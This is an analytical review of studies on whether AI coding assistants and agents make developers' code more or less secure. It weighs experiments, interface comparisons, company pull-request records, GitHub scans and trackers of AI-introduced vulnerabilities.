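*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* measured programming experience in years. In its results table, an increase of one standard deviation, or about five years, multiplied the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.23 (95% interval 1.05 to 1.45). The text gives 1.43 for the same effect, but the next sentence describes it as a 23% increase. The table is more likely to be right because its figure agrees with the standard error and p-value beside it.

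The researchers conclude that Gemini cannot fully substitute for experience, but the estimates in their table leave this less clear. The odds ratio for paid Gemini was 1.54, about what their statistical model would predict for ten extra years of programming. Experience still mattered after they accounted for Gemini, but they did not test whether it mattered less to people who had Gemini, as it would if Gemini substituted for experience. Because nobody can assign experience at random, experienced developers may also have differed in other ways, such as how much effort they put in.

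Eleven Gemini users said they used their experience or skill to judge its suggestions. One, who already knew about password storage, noticed that Gemini's first answer would store passwords as plain text and then checked each step for security. Another said they trusted Gemini because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether its code was insecure.

Security experience, unlike programming experience, did not improve the scores. Participants who reported security experience had slightly lower odds of avoiding a flaw (odds ratio 0.77, p = 0.15). The researchers suggest that overconfident people may have paid less attention. The category was also broad, since it included anyone who had taken a single course. Only three of the 159 participants had a degree in IT security.

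The average security scores, out of 5, look more interesting when split by group. The number of people is in brackets.

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security experience | 1.80 (20) | 2.12 (17) | 2.68 (19) |
| Some security experience | 1.81 (27) | 2.04 (24) | 2.00 (31) |

With paid Gemini, people without security experience scored 0.88 points higher than similar people without AI. For people with security experience, the gain was only 0.19. This looks like the pattern in which novices gain most, but the usual explanation doesn't apply because the two groups did equally well without AI. The difference must come from how they used Gemini or from chance.

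The researchers suggest that people who knew less may have relied on Gemini more or asked it more pointed security questions. Relying on it more would help if Gemini's code was better than what they would have written, as it seems to have been for passwords. People with some training would then have done worse by trusting their own judgment. Participants reported adopting about 57% of Gemini's suggestions on average. Comparing that share between people with and without security experience would be a simple test of whether those who knew less relied on Gemini more, though people may not remember the share accurately.

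Chance is at least as good an explanation. The gap between the two gains is 0.69 points, with a standard error of about 0.48 calculated from the published variances. If security experience made no difference to the benefit from Gemini, a gap this large would still appear about 15% of the time. With free Gemini, the gains were nearly the same, at 0.32 and 0.23. Each average also depends heavily on individual scores. At least one of the 19 people whose scores averaged 2.68 had a perfect 5, and if that person had scored 2, the average would have been 2.52.

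The researchers had not planned to test whether Gemini helped one group more than the other. Splitting results after the fact can usually turn up some subgroup that did unusually well, so a result like this is little more than a reason to run another experiment. That experiment would need about four times as many people to detect a difference between two gains as it would to detect a single gain of the same size.

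### Experience and working code

There is better evidence that experience helps people write working code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, developers were more likely to get the Google login working if they had more programming experience (p = 0.041) or had used the library before (p = 0.046). Those familiar with the security protocol and those who often used Copilot also did somewhat better, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

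Only two developers failed with Copilot, so most of the information about who fails comes from those who worked without it. Copilot seems to have helped many less experienced developers get past a point where they would have got stuck, as GPT-4 did for the weaker consultants on the tasks it could do well.

None of this experience led to a secure login. Developers of every background left out the same protections. Using the library in an earlier project may have taught some people to build the login insecurely, although people who had used the connection library before chose an outdated protocol slightly less often.

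### Students who were asked to store passwords securely

The best evidence about attention predates AI assistants. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to write the registration and login code for a social network. They told half the students that the study was about secure password storage and asked them to store the passwords securely. They told the other half that the study was about how easy Java frameworks are to use, and did not mention security.

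*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) reports that the half of the students who were not asked for a secure solution all stored the passwords as plain text. In that half, 10% at least attempted a secure solution, compared with 70% of those who were asked for one.

*If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) combines these results with those of a second study of 20 students. Across the two studies, none of the 20 students who were not asked for security stored the passwords securely, though two tried and gave up. Of the 20 whose instructions included a sentence asking for security, 12 achieved at least some. A gap that large would appear by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments. It is also larger than any difference in security between people with and without an assistant in the five programming experiments.

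Naiakshina and colleagues describe students who understood password security well but did not apply it, and others who knew very little but produced secure code. Most students tried to get the program running first and thought about security afterwards, even when they had been asked for it. All those who achieved security did so by copying code from elsewhere. An assistant that suggests a good example could help in the same way as the web pages they copied from, if people ask it the right question.

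Of the 28 students with insecure solutions, 15 said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. This fits the usual objection to laboratory studies, that people don't care about code nobody will use. To test that objection, Naiakshina and colleagues posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration page for a photo-sharing site. They asked only some of the freelancers to store passwords securely, and offered either €100 or €200.

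The freelancers behaved much like the students. Asking for security made a statistically significant difference, but higher payment made no detectable difference. Some freelancers said afterwards that they would have stored passwords securely without being asked, but their first submissions were insecure. The researchers accidentally sent the first 17 freelancers code that already imported two security libraries, which might have revealed the study's purpose. None of those who weren't asked for security acted on this clue.

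Asking developers for secure storage does not teach them how to provide it, either. Several freelancers used Base64, which only rewrites data in a different alphabet, so anyone can reverse it. In a pilot, one freelancer first stored passwords in plain text, then switched to encryption with a key when the researchers asked for secure storage. Encryption is safer than plain text, but anyone who steals the key along with the database can read every password.

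These studies suggest that instructions can reverse the apparent effect of an assistant. If an assistant stored passwords insecurely half the time and nobody noticed, half of its users would fail. Their failure rate would be 50 percentage points lower than that of the students who were not asked for security, all of whom failed, but 10 points higher than that of the students who were asked, 40% of whom failed. To match the second group, the assistant's users would have to catch a fifth of the bad suggestions.

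People who are thinking about security probably check AI suggestions more carefully and ask for safer code, so an instruction to store passwords securely would also improve the work of people told to use AI. That would fit the study by Yardim and colleagues, in which freelancers told both to use AI and to store passwords securely did well.

### What the five experiments told participants

None of the five teams left security out entirely, but they mentioned it in different ways.

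| Experiment | What the researchers told participants about security |
|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | They would solve security-related programming problems |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Recruitment talks named security as one possible measure, along with time and functionality; the written assignment and the tests covered only functionality |
| Asare and colleagues | They should write secure code (said aloud and in the written instructions) |
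| *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* | "Please pay attention to the security aspects" (in the task description) |
| *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* | The researchers would evaluate their solutions for both correctness and security |

Participants in the Stanford experiment, which found harm, were told that security mattered, as were those in three of the four experiments that found no clear difference. The students in the linked-list experiment had the weakest reminder, and they did not do worse with the assistant either. Instructions alone therefore can't explain why the results differ. The comparison is imperfect because some of the linked-list students came from a course on application security and may not have needed a reminder.

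The Stanford tasks also made the need for security easier to see than the other tasks did. Asare and colleagues point out that other requirements hid the security risks in their own problems and in the shopping list, while Perry and colleagues asked directly for encryption or a signature. The instructions for the sandboxed directory even stated the security rule that files outside the folder must stay off limits. But participants still had to know how a path can lead outside a folder, which a general warning about security does not tell them.

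None of the five teams varied the instructions, so nobody knows how much the warning changed their results. A better design would assign people at random to four groups, with and without an assistant and with and without a request for security. The password studies suggest that people who aren't asked for security would leave far more flaws when working alone, which would give the assistant more to prevent. Leaving out the request is also more realistic, since a manager who asks for a login page often doesn't mention security.

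### Asking the assistant for security

Developers can pay attention to security themselves without asking the assistant to do so. In the Java experiment, only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. The two who brought it up deliberately had both rated their familiarity with security as high or very high, though two people are too few to show a pattern.

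The Stanford participants also rarely asked the assistant about security. Perry and colleagues report that 4.3% of users mentioned security or safety in a request. That figure appears to be a share of all 47 participants, although only 33 had the assistant. If so, it represents two people, or 6% of those with the assistant.

One of the two Java developers began by telling Copilot, "You are a tech architect and security expert". The code it returned for the encrypted connection still contained all three kinds of misuse, including accepting any certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. The developer then asked Copilot to double-check the code for security, and it fixed the certificate problem. The other developer had a working Google login and asked for a security review. Copilot recommended encrypting stored credentials, among other things, but the developer left the code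 as it was.

The researchers wanted to know what would have happened if every developer had asked Copilot for a security review. For the 38 developers whose conversations with Copilot were still available, they added a final request: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices". The results depended heavily on the security flaw.

| Flaw | What Copilot did when asked for a review |
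|---|---|
| Outdated or unspecified protocol version | Fixed 13 of 14 cases and gave relevant advice on the other |
| Accepting any certificate | Fixed the only case |
| No check of the server's name | Fixed 42% of cases and gave advice in 45% of the rest |
| Unprotected application secrets | Gave advice, but could not remove secrets that developers had already put in the code or a file |
| Unprotected access tokens | Suggested hidden files or restricted permissions, which an attacker with full access could get around |
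| No `state` value, no check that the other side is Google, no PKCE | Did not mention them |

If everyone had sent this request and kept the changes, up to 42% of the encrypted connections might have been fully secure, compared with none in the actual experiment. An unassisted group without such a review would have stayed at zero, so the experiment might have shown a large benefit from Copilot. All the Google logins would still have been insecure. For the last row of the table, a developer would have had to already know about the missing protections and ask for them by name, although models newer than GPT-4o may find more of them without help.

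The researchers sent these requests after the sessions ended, so the results show what Copilot would have offered, not what developers would have done with it. For about a third of the connections without a server-name check, Copilot neither fixed the problem nor gave advice about it. Where it only gave advice, the developer would still have had to act on it, and the one participant who got such advice during the experiment did not follow it.

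## Inline completions, chat and coding agents

Someone looking for a known flaw still has to read the code closely enough to see it, and how closely people read may depend on how the assistant presents the code. In one of the two 2022 experiments, participants copied answers from a panel, while in the other they accepted short completions as they typed. This difference in interface could explain why only one team found harm.

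### What each form asks of the user

An inline completion is short, and the user doesn't have to ask for it. Sandoval and colleagues limited theirs to 64 tokens so that the model would not write beyond the function the student was working on. The code appears among lines the user has just written, so it is easy to compare with what they had in mind. Accepting it takes one keystroke and doesn't always mean the user approves of it. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *The RealHumanEval* that programmers often accept a suggestion to see it in the editor's normal colours, then delete it or check it later.

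A chat assistant requires more effort at the start, because the user has to write a request, read an answer that may be a whole function, and move the code into the file. People who have gone to this trouble probably want to use the answer. In the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, participants were three to ten times more likely to accept an inline completion they had requested with a key than one that appeared by itself. They presumably asked when they needed help, so this doesn't show that asking makes people less critical.

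A coding agent changes the files itself. Kerr, Parasrampuria and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants*, watched 20 students use GitHub Copilot in mid-2025, when it offered inline completions, chat and an agent mode. In agent mode, a single request could change several files, and the student then chose whether to keep or undo the edits. One student said, "I'm about 70% confident in this. I'm going to keep the changes."

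| | Inline completion | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount of code | Part of a line to a few lines | A function or a short script | Changes across several files |
| What the user does to get it | Pauses while typing | Writes a request | Describes a task |
| If the user then does nothing | The code stays out of the file | The code stays out of the file | The edits are already in place, waiting for a decision |
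| What the user has to check | Whether the next lines fit | Whether the function is right, including its choice of library | Whether the whole change is right, including parts the user never thought about |

The interface also affects how much context the model receives, and therefore how often it is wrong. The assistant in the linked-list experiment automatically received up to 1,800 tokens of the code before the cursor. In the Stanford experiment, the model received only what the participant typed or pasted into the panel. One participant who needed C code got JavaScript and had to add "function in c" to the request. Participants who included the function's declaration, or asked for small helper functions, got more secure code.

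The context that an inline assistant gathers automatically can also be incomplete. The definition of a list item was in a separate file that the assistant could not read, so two students copied it into their own file as a comment. An interface can therefore change the share of wrong suggestions (a) as well as the catch rate (c).

### Five set-ups that differ in everything at once

| Experiment | How the code arrived | Model | Language | Security with the assistant |
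|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Answers to typed requests in a separate panel, copied by hand | codex-davinci-002 | Python, JavaScript, C | Worse on four of five tasks |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Inline completions | code-cushman-001 | C | No clear difference |
| Asare and colleagues | GitHub Copilot in the editor, used however people liked | Codex | C | No clear difference |
| *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* | Chat with Gemini, next to the participant's usual editor | Free or paid Gemini | Python | No clear difference, better on average |
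| *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* | Inline completions, chat and suggested fixes in the editor | GPT-4o | Java | No clear difference |

The Stanford and Gemini experiments have the most different results of the five, even though participants in both had to ask for code and copy it over themselves. This suggests that copying from a separate window didn't cause the harm. Newer models could explain the difference, because an interface that encourages people to accept whole answers does harm only if those answers are worse than what they would write themselves.

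In the experiments by Sandoval and colleagues and Asare and colleagues, which seem to support the idea that completions are safer, participants wrote C with a model from the Codex family. The Stanford experiment also included a C task, and the panel did no overall harm there, though nobody copied its output. So the language explains these results just as well as the interface does. Perry and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of the linked-list experiment to the latter's weaker model, fixed settings and single language.

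The Java experiment's results apply to Copilot as a whole, not to chat or inline completions separately, because participants with Copilot could switch between the two at any time. Some typed requests into the chat panel, and others wrote instructions as code comments and waited for a completion.

Comparing these five studies cannot settle the question, because they differ in interface, model, language, time limit and participants. With only five results, almost any of these differences could seem to explain why the studies disagree.

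### Experiments that compare the forms directly

Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models*, had 24 programmers complete three Python tasks, such as analysing the text of a website or adding text to a PDF template. Each person did one task with only a web browser, one with GitHub Copilot's inline completions and one with a chat panel running GPT-3. The researchers rotated the order and which tool went with which task. They allowed about 15 minutes per task and tested every feature participants wrote.

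| | Browser only | Inline completions | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose features all passed the tests | 14 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| AI code snippets accepted per person | None | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| Average length of an accepted snippet | None | 43 characters | 205 characters |

The form of assistance clearly changed how people accepted code. They accepted code more than twice as often with completions as with chat, in pieces roughly one line long. The pieces they accepted from chat were almost five times as long. Yet the share of features that worked barely differed between the three conditions (p = 0.73). With 24 people, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

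Participants implemented about 65% more features per minute with either assistant. If the same share of features failed, participants also produced about 65% more faulty features per minute, so the choice of denominator matters here, as it did in the linked-list experiment.

With either form of AI, people mostly stopped searching the web. Four of the 24 used the browser when they had completions, and two did when they had chat. If searching less leads to omissions, as the Stanford experiment suggests, switching from chat to completions may not prevent them.

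Weber and colleagues used different models for inline completions and chat, so their comparison also can't separate the effect of the interface from that of the model. Mozannar and colleagues came closer to isolating the interface by using matching versions of the same models. They gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many small Python problems as they could. Some had no AI, some had inline completions from one of three models, and some had a chat window with one of four models. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, except for the GPT-4o group, which they added later. Nobody could search the web or paste in text from outside.

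The number of problems people solved did not differ significantly between groups. People without AI took 400 seconds per problem on average. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less (p = 0.04), and those with the weakest model, CodeLlama-7b, took 10 seconds more. For a given model, people performed about equally well with completions and with chat, but they rated chat as significantly more helpful. The choice of model seems to have affected speed more than the choice between completions and chat.

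These results provide little evidence about the errors that matter in the security experiments. Participants could press a button to test their code, so someone who accepted a faulty suggestion would often have found out within seconds. The researchers counted a problem as solved only if the code passed a hidden set of tests. Insecure code usually passes such tests, and Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't cover it.

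They also found that the acceptance rate is a poor measure of quality. People accepted 5% of the completions from CodeLlama-34b and 9% of those from the weaker CodeLlama-7b, yet they worked faster with CodeLlama-34b. More than half of those who commented on CodeLlama-34b's completions complained that the completions ignored the context. Some were in the wrong programming language.

### Evidence on security

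In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, developers accepted far more planted code from the chat assistant than from inline completions when ordinary tests didn't reveal the flaws, although people in the survey trusted completions more. The chat assistant delivered a complete block of code that ran, which a developer could hand in without writing anything. Completions came in pieces, and some developers never saw the planted ones. Developers using completions therefore encountered less bad code and perhaps also read it more closely, but with ten people in each group we can't tell how much each effect contributed to the gap.

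*HiLDe* (2025) changed the interface while keeping the quality of the suggestions similar. Participants used an ordinary completion assistant, which let them browse up to five complete alternatives for each suggestion, as Copilot does. They also used HiLDe, which highlighted the points within a suggestion where the model had made an important choice and offered alternatives at each one. Participants weren't told to focus on security, but were asked for code they would feel comfortable publishing. They produced significantly fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe.

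This is the best evidence that the interface alone can change the security of finished code. Showing people where a decision had been made seems to have helped. For example, a highlighted choice of encryption mode might prompt someone who knows little about encryption to look it up. Both assistants in the study offered completions, so the result does not show that completions are safer than chat.

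The interface may explain why the two 2022 experiments disagree, but this is still conjecture. A direct test would be to repeat the Stanford tasks with one current model, randomly assigning about 100 people each to completions, a chat panel or no assistant.

### Reviewing an agent's finished work

With a completion, the user reviews code while writing it. With an agent, they may see the code for the first time when it is finished. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, studied how this changes a developer's work. They watched 19 experienced developers use their usual coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then had each one draw a diagram of how they supervise an agent. The researchers combined the diagrams into seven stages:

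- **Plan:** the developer describes the goal, the limits and what counts as success.
- **Monitor:** the developer follows the agent's reasoning and edits while it works.
- **Wait:** the developer leaves it running and does something else. One said he might work on another task or watch YouTube.
- **Review:** the developer inspects the finished change.
- **Teach:** the developer tells the agent what to correct.
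- **Manual Fix:** the developer makes the correction by hand.
- **Update Assets:** the developer records lessons in files that the agent will read next time.

The researchers started from an older framework for supervising autopilots and industrial robots, which treats checking the result as part of monitoring. The developers described checking as a separate stage. They read the code and the list of changed lines, ran tests and tried out the new feature, often in several rounds. If they found a problem, they corrected it through the agent or by hand, then reviewed the work again.

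One developer said that a plan never captures everything he intends, so the agent guesses at the rest, and he sees the guesses only at review. Someone reviewing a finished change has to judge whether each step is right, as with an inline completion, and also notice which decisions the agent made without asking and which steps it left out. Many of the flaws in the security experiments were missing checks, which don't appear in a list of changed lines.

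Another developer said he reviews by first seeing how many tests passed and then trying the feature himself. Both steps check whether the software works, so they would have missed the weak signing library in the Stanford experiment, as the participant's own tests did.

Park and colleagues also analysed 102 discussions among developers on Reddit. In the 30 that they coded first, 366 of the 1,114 excerpts about supervision concerned review, compared with 73 about monitoring. The researchers had picked the discussions with the most material on supervision, so these counts don't measure how developers spend their time. Many developers tried to reduce review work by planning in more detail, and some had one agent check another's work.

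An agent can also change which errors are left to find, because it can run the code and repair whatever fails. Suppose that a model makes errors in 40% of the parts of a program, and that three-quarters of these errors cause a test to fail. A person using chat runs the tests and catches 90% of the visible errors, but only 20% of the hidden ones. The share of parts that end up wrong is

0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 11%

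Now suppose that an agent fixes all the visible errors before handing over its work. The reviewer again catches 20% of the hidden ones, which leaves 8% of the parts wrong. The overall catch rate has fallen from 72.5% to 20%, but the finished work is better. Even if the reviewer caught nothing, only 10% of the parts would be wrong. These numbers are made up, and the result could reverse if the agent wrote more code or made more hidden errors. But a low catch rate among people who review agents' work would not by itself prove that agents make the work worse.

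Other agents may catch some of the bugs that human reviewers miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs from real projects. Human reviewers had found half of these bugs before the code became part of the project, and people discovered the other half only later. The best agent found 79.6% of the early bugs and 64.2% of the late ones, or 71.9% on average. The paper compares this with 50% for humans, but that figure results from how the researchers chose the bugs, and the test leaves out bugs that nobody ever found. The comparison therefore can't show that agents review better than people. The 64.2% does suggest that adding an AI reviewer would catch many of the bugs that human reviewers miss. The agents did considerably worse on code from the researchers' own company, with a drop of up to 25.5%.

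Park and colleagues' framework shows where errors could get through but not how often they do, because they did not count the errors that developers missed. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that in real projects, a scanner flagged vulnerabilities about 3.8 times as often in code that developers left largely to agents as in code that people wrote alone. But the developers chose which work to hand over, which may explain some of the difference. An experiment could remove that choice by randomly assigning people to work alone or with completions, chat answers or finished agent changes that contain the same planted flaws.

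## What records of everyday use show

The experiments ended when participants handed in their code, but at a company the code then goes to reviewers and customers, and someone has to repair what breaks. Companies and code-hosting sites such as GitHub keep records of these later steps. The records cover thousands of changes instead of a few dozen programs, and the people who made them had real deadlines and reputations at stake.

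Records of everyday use lack random assignment, because developers usually decide for themselves whether to use an assistant. They rarely show which lines an assistant wrote, since accepted code looks like any other code in the file. Some flaws take months or years to find, and by then the developers, the code and the assistant may all have changed.

### A company that set out to double its output

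He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked developers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the code. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, first mainly Cursor and then Claude Code.

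The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used which tool. Early adopters had submitted far more changes than their colleagues even before they used AI, so comparing users with non-users would have overstated the tools' effect. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. This method, difference-in-differences, removes stable differences between people and trends that affect everyone, but not the effect of other changes that coincide with a developer's first use of AI, such as a move to a busier project.

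The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The researchers looked for a drop in quality by counting reverts, which undo an earlier change, often because it broke something. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been more active in general, not just fixing more bugs. The researchers conclude that quality did not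 suddenly drop, but they do not rule out slower or less visible harm.

### Same rate, more faults

The number of faulty changes can rise even if the share that are reverted stays the same. A company that reverts 2% of its changes will revert 20 if it merges 1,000 and 40 if it merges 2,000. The researchers estimate that by April 2026, AI use at the company they studied had raised pull requests per developer to 1.8 times their earlier level, reverts to 1.4 times and bug fixes to 2.6 times. Whether the extra faults matter depends on whether the extra code was worth having, as with the total number of flaws in the linked-list experiment.

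The rise in bug fixes is harder to interpret. Before the target, developers submitted about one bug fix for every two new features, and the estimates imply about three for every five by April 2026. The new code may have needed more repairs, or AI may have made it easy to clear a backlog of old bugs. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the company's list of reported bugs.

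The revert rate also misses the kind of flaw that the security experiments counted. Developers revert a change when something visibly goes wrong, and a flaw like the weak signing library in the Stanford experiment might never cause a visible problem. If such a flaw does surface, its revert may be counted against the output of a later month. The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled in about a year, so a flaw that took a year to appear would look about a third as common as it was.

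In the paper, AI-labelled changes were about six percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This describes what developers used AI for, not how often AI-written changes were later undone. The labels and the usage logs are both imperfect. Of the 113 developers with no logged use of Cursor or Claude Code, 36 had submitted at least one AI-labelled change, so the company could not cleanly separate users from non-users even with detailed logs.

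### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, measured the code itself. The researchers found 806 open-source projects on GitHub that contained a settings file for Cursor, and used the date the file first appeared as the date of adoption. They matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones without the file and followed both groups monthly from January 2024 to August 2025. SonarQube, a static analysis tool, counted possible problems with reliability, security and ease of maintenance, and scored the code's cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard it is to follow.

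| Outcome after adopting Cursor | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Code complexity | +42% | +27% to +57% |

(The intervals come from the published standard errors.) The extra speed lasted only about two months, while the warnings and the complexity persisted.

The researchers then used a second model of how each project's size, speed and warnings affected one another over time. In it, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings beyond what the growth of the code explained, but it still raised complexity by about 9%. They conclude that projects growing this fast would have collected about as many warnings without Cursor. That fits the company's steady revert rate and the linked-list experiment, where severe flaws per line did not rise. But the second model supports this conclusion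 less than it seems to. The first model's listed controls also include lines of code, so the effect on warnings disappears partly because of the second model's other assumptions.

The settings file shows only that someone tried Cursor, not how much of the code it wrote. At least 382 of the 806 projects also had traces of other AI tools, and developers on the comparison projects could have used ChatGPT without leaving a trace. The estimates therefore describe the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, not the effect of using AI compared with using none. The increases in warnings and complexity were larger when the analysis included only projects where the people who edited the Cursor file had made most of the changes, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused them.

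### Flaws in AI-written files on GitHub

Another approach is to collect code that developers say an assistant wrote and check it for flaws. In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), Fu, Liang and colleagues searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot" in comments and project descriptions. They removed solutions to programming puzzles and kept 733 Python and JavaScript files, almost all of which involved Copilot. Two static analysis tools scanned each file, and two researchers checked every warning by hand to remove false alarms.

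The AI-written code in 200 files (27.3%) had at least one weakness, for a total of 628. The most common was the use of predictable random numbers, followed by code injection and cross-site scripting. The weaknesses fell into 43 types, some of which pose little direct security risk, such as code that never runs.

The 27.3% does not show whether Copilot made the code worse, because there was no comparison with similar files that people had written alone. It corresponds roughly to a·(1−c) in the formula, the errors that came from the assistant and got past the user, and leaves out b. It also depends on file length, since a longer file has more places for a flaw. The median file had 74 lines, while the worst had 22 weaknesses in 1,595 lines. The sample may also be unusual, because most of the projects were small and little known, and few developers announce that an assistant wrote their code.

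A later study, Schreiber and Tippe's *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), found less than half that rate. It identified weaknesses in 12.1% of 7,703 files that developers had credited to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT. But 39% of the files collected for the study involved using AI to write documentation. If the 7,703 include those files and none of them contained flaws, the rate among the rest would be about 20%. Both studies found lower rates than the 40% that Pearce and colleagues measured on tasks with built-in traps, although the three teams checked the code in different ways.

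### Accepted suggestions

Company logs can show every suggestion a developer accepted or rejected. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 inline completions that 113 developers at a large technology company saw over six months. The developers rejected most of them. The paper does not give the exact share, but its accuracy figures imply that developers accepted only about one in ten during the last part of the period.

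This is far below the 84% that Asare and colleagues saw in their experiment, where most people were using Copilot for the first time. The difference is partly due to how suggestions are counted, since an editor at work may offer one at every pause, and typing past it counts as a rejection. But if people in experiments do take more of their code from the assistant, experiments show a larger effect than everyday use would, whether the assistant leads to more errors or fewer.

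Developers who had accepted many suggestions were more likely to accept the next one. The length of a suggestion and its similarity to the surrounding code made little difference. Jiang and colleagues built a program that used 12 facts, such as the developer's past acceptance rate and the version of the editor, to predict whether the developer would accept each suggestion. None of the facts described the suggestion itself, but the program was right 92% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions.

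It is tempting to conclude that these developers accepted code out of habit, without judging it. But a developer may accept many suggestions because the assistant is good at that developer's kind of work. Nobody checked whether the suggestions were correct, and without that, an acceptance rate can't measure overreliance. If g is the share of correct suggestions that a person accepts, the acceptance rate is

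(1−a)·g + a·(1−c)

A developer's acceptance rate alone is not enough to work out what share of wrong suggestions they catch. If 30% of suggestions are wrong and a developer accepts 30% of all suggestions, they could be accepting 43% of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones, which is a catch rate of 100%. They could also be accepting every wrong suggestion and no correct ones, which is a catch rate of zero. Most people are somewhere in between.

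A falling acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. Developers accepted fewer suggestions in newer versions of the editor, and the researchers think this was because the model had not kept up with changes in software libraries. If so, the developers were rejecting more suggestions, as careful users should, because the assistant had got worse.

*Evolving with AI*, a study of developers' activity from January 2026, found that the amount of debugging stayed stable among AI users and fell among non-users. It does not establish whether the AI users had more bugs to fix or were checking their code more carefully. In its survey, 48% of respondents thought that AI had improved their code and 10% thought that it had made it worse. These opinions may be unreliable, since participants in the security experiments often overrated their own code.

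### Company trials and vendors' figures

A company could avoid self-selection by choosing at random who gets an assistant and then counting the defects in everyone's code for a year. In the company study, He and colleagues cite randomised trials, some of them run inside companies, for their finding that developers with AI finished tasks 21% to 56% faster. They cite no trial that tracked defects after the code went into use.

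The closest evidence comes from *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial that was not limited to one company. Some developers wrote Java code with an assistant and some without, and other developers then extended the code without AI. The trial found no reliable evidence that the AI-assisted code was slower or faster to extend. The first developer's skill in Java mattered more. This is somewhat reassuring about maintenance, at least for assistants that predate coding agents, but the trial did not test whether the code was secure.

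Companies that sell software checks have published more alarming numbers, two of which appear in *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper that proposes a security check for AI-written code. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, reported about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. Veracode, which sells security testing, found flaws in 45% of the code that models wrote for 80 test tasks. Both companies profit if customers worry about AI-written code, just as companies that sell assistants profit from reports that assistants speed up work. Veracode also tested only models, so its figure has no human baseline. CodeRabbit did compare AI-written code with human-written code, but if it counted issues per change, the size of the changes could explain much of the gap. At the company that doubled its output, AI-labelled changes had about 56% more lines than others.

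### Published vulnerabilities

Researchers at Georgia Tech run a public tracker, the Vibe Security Radar, which looks for known vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. For each published vulnerability with a known fix, the software finds the earlier change that created the flaw and checks whether that change carries an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author tag. A language model then checks whether the change really caused the vulnerability.

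The tracker's page, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, listed 78 cases up to 24 March 2026, 43 of them critical or high in severity. The team had scanned 46,831 security notices, but only about 11,200 (24%) had a fix to trace, so the confirmed cases are about 0.7% of those the method could check. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* puts the total for the second half of 2025 at about 18.

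Most AI involvement probably goes unrecorded, since developers can remove the signatures and inline completions usually leave none. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, the researcher Hanqing Zhao cites OpenClaw, a project that seems to be mostly AI-written. It had more than 300 security notices, but the team could confirm AI's role in only about 20. Zhao estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times the confirmed count, which would be about 3.5% to 7% of the traceable vulnerabilities.

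Even the corrected figure can't show whether AI-written code is more or less secure than human code without knowing how much of the code at risk AI wrote. A 5% share of vulnerabilities would be bad if AI wrote 2% of that code, but would look good if it wrote 20%. The share would look better than it should, though, because many vulnerabilities published in 2026 are in code older than the assistants, and flaws in recent code have had less time to surface.

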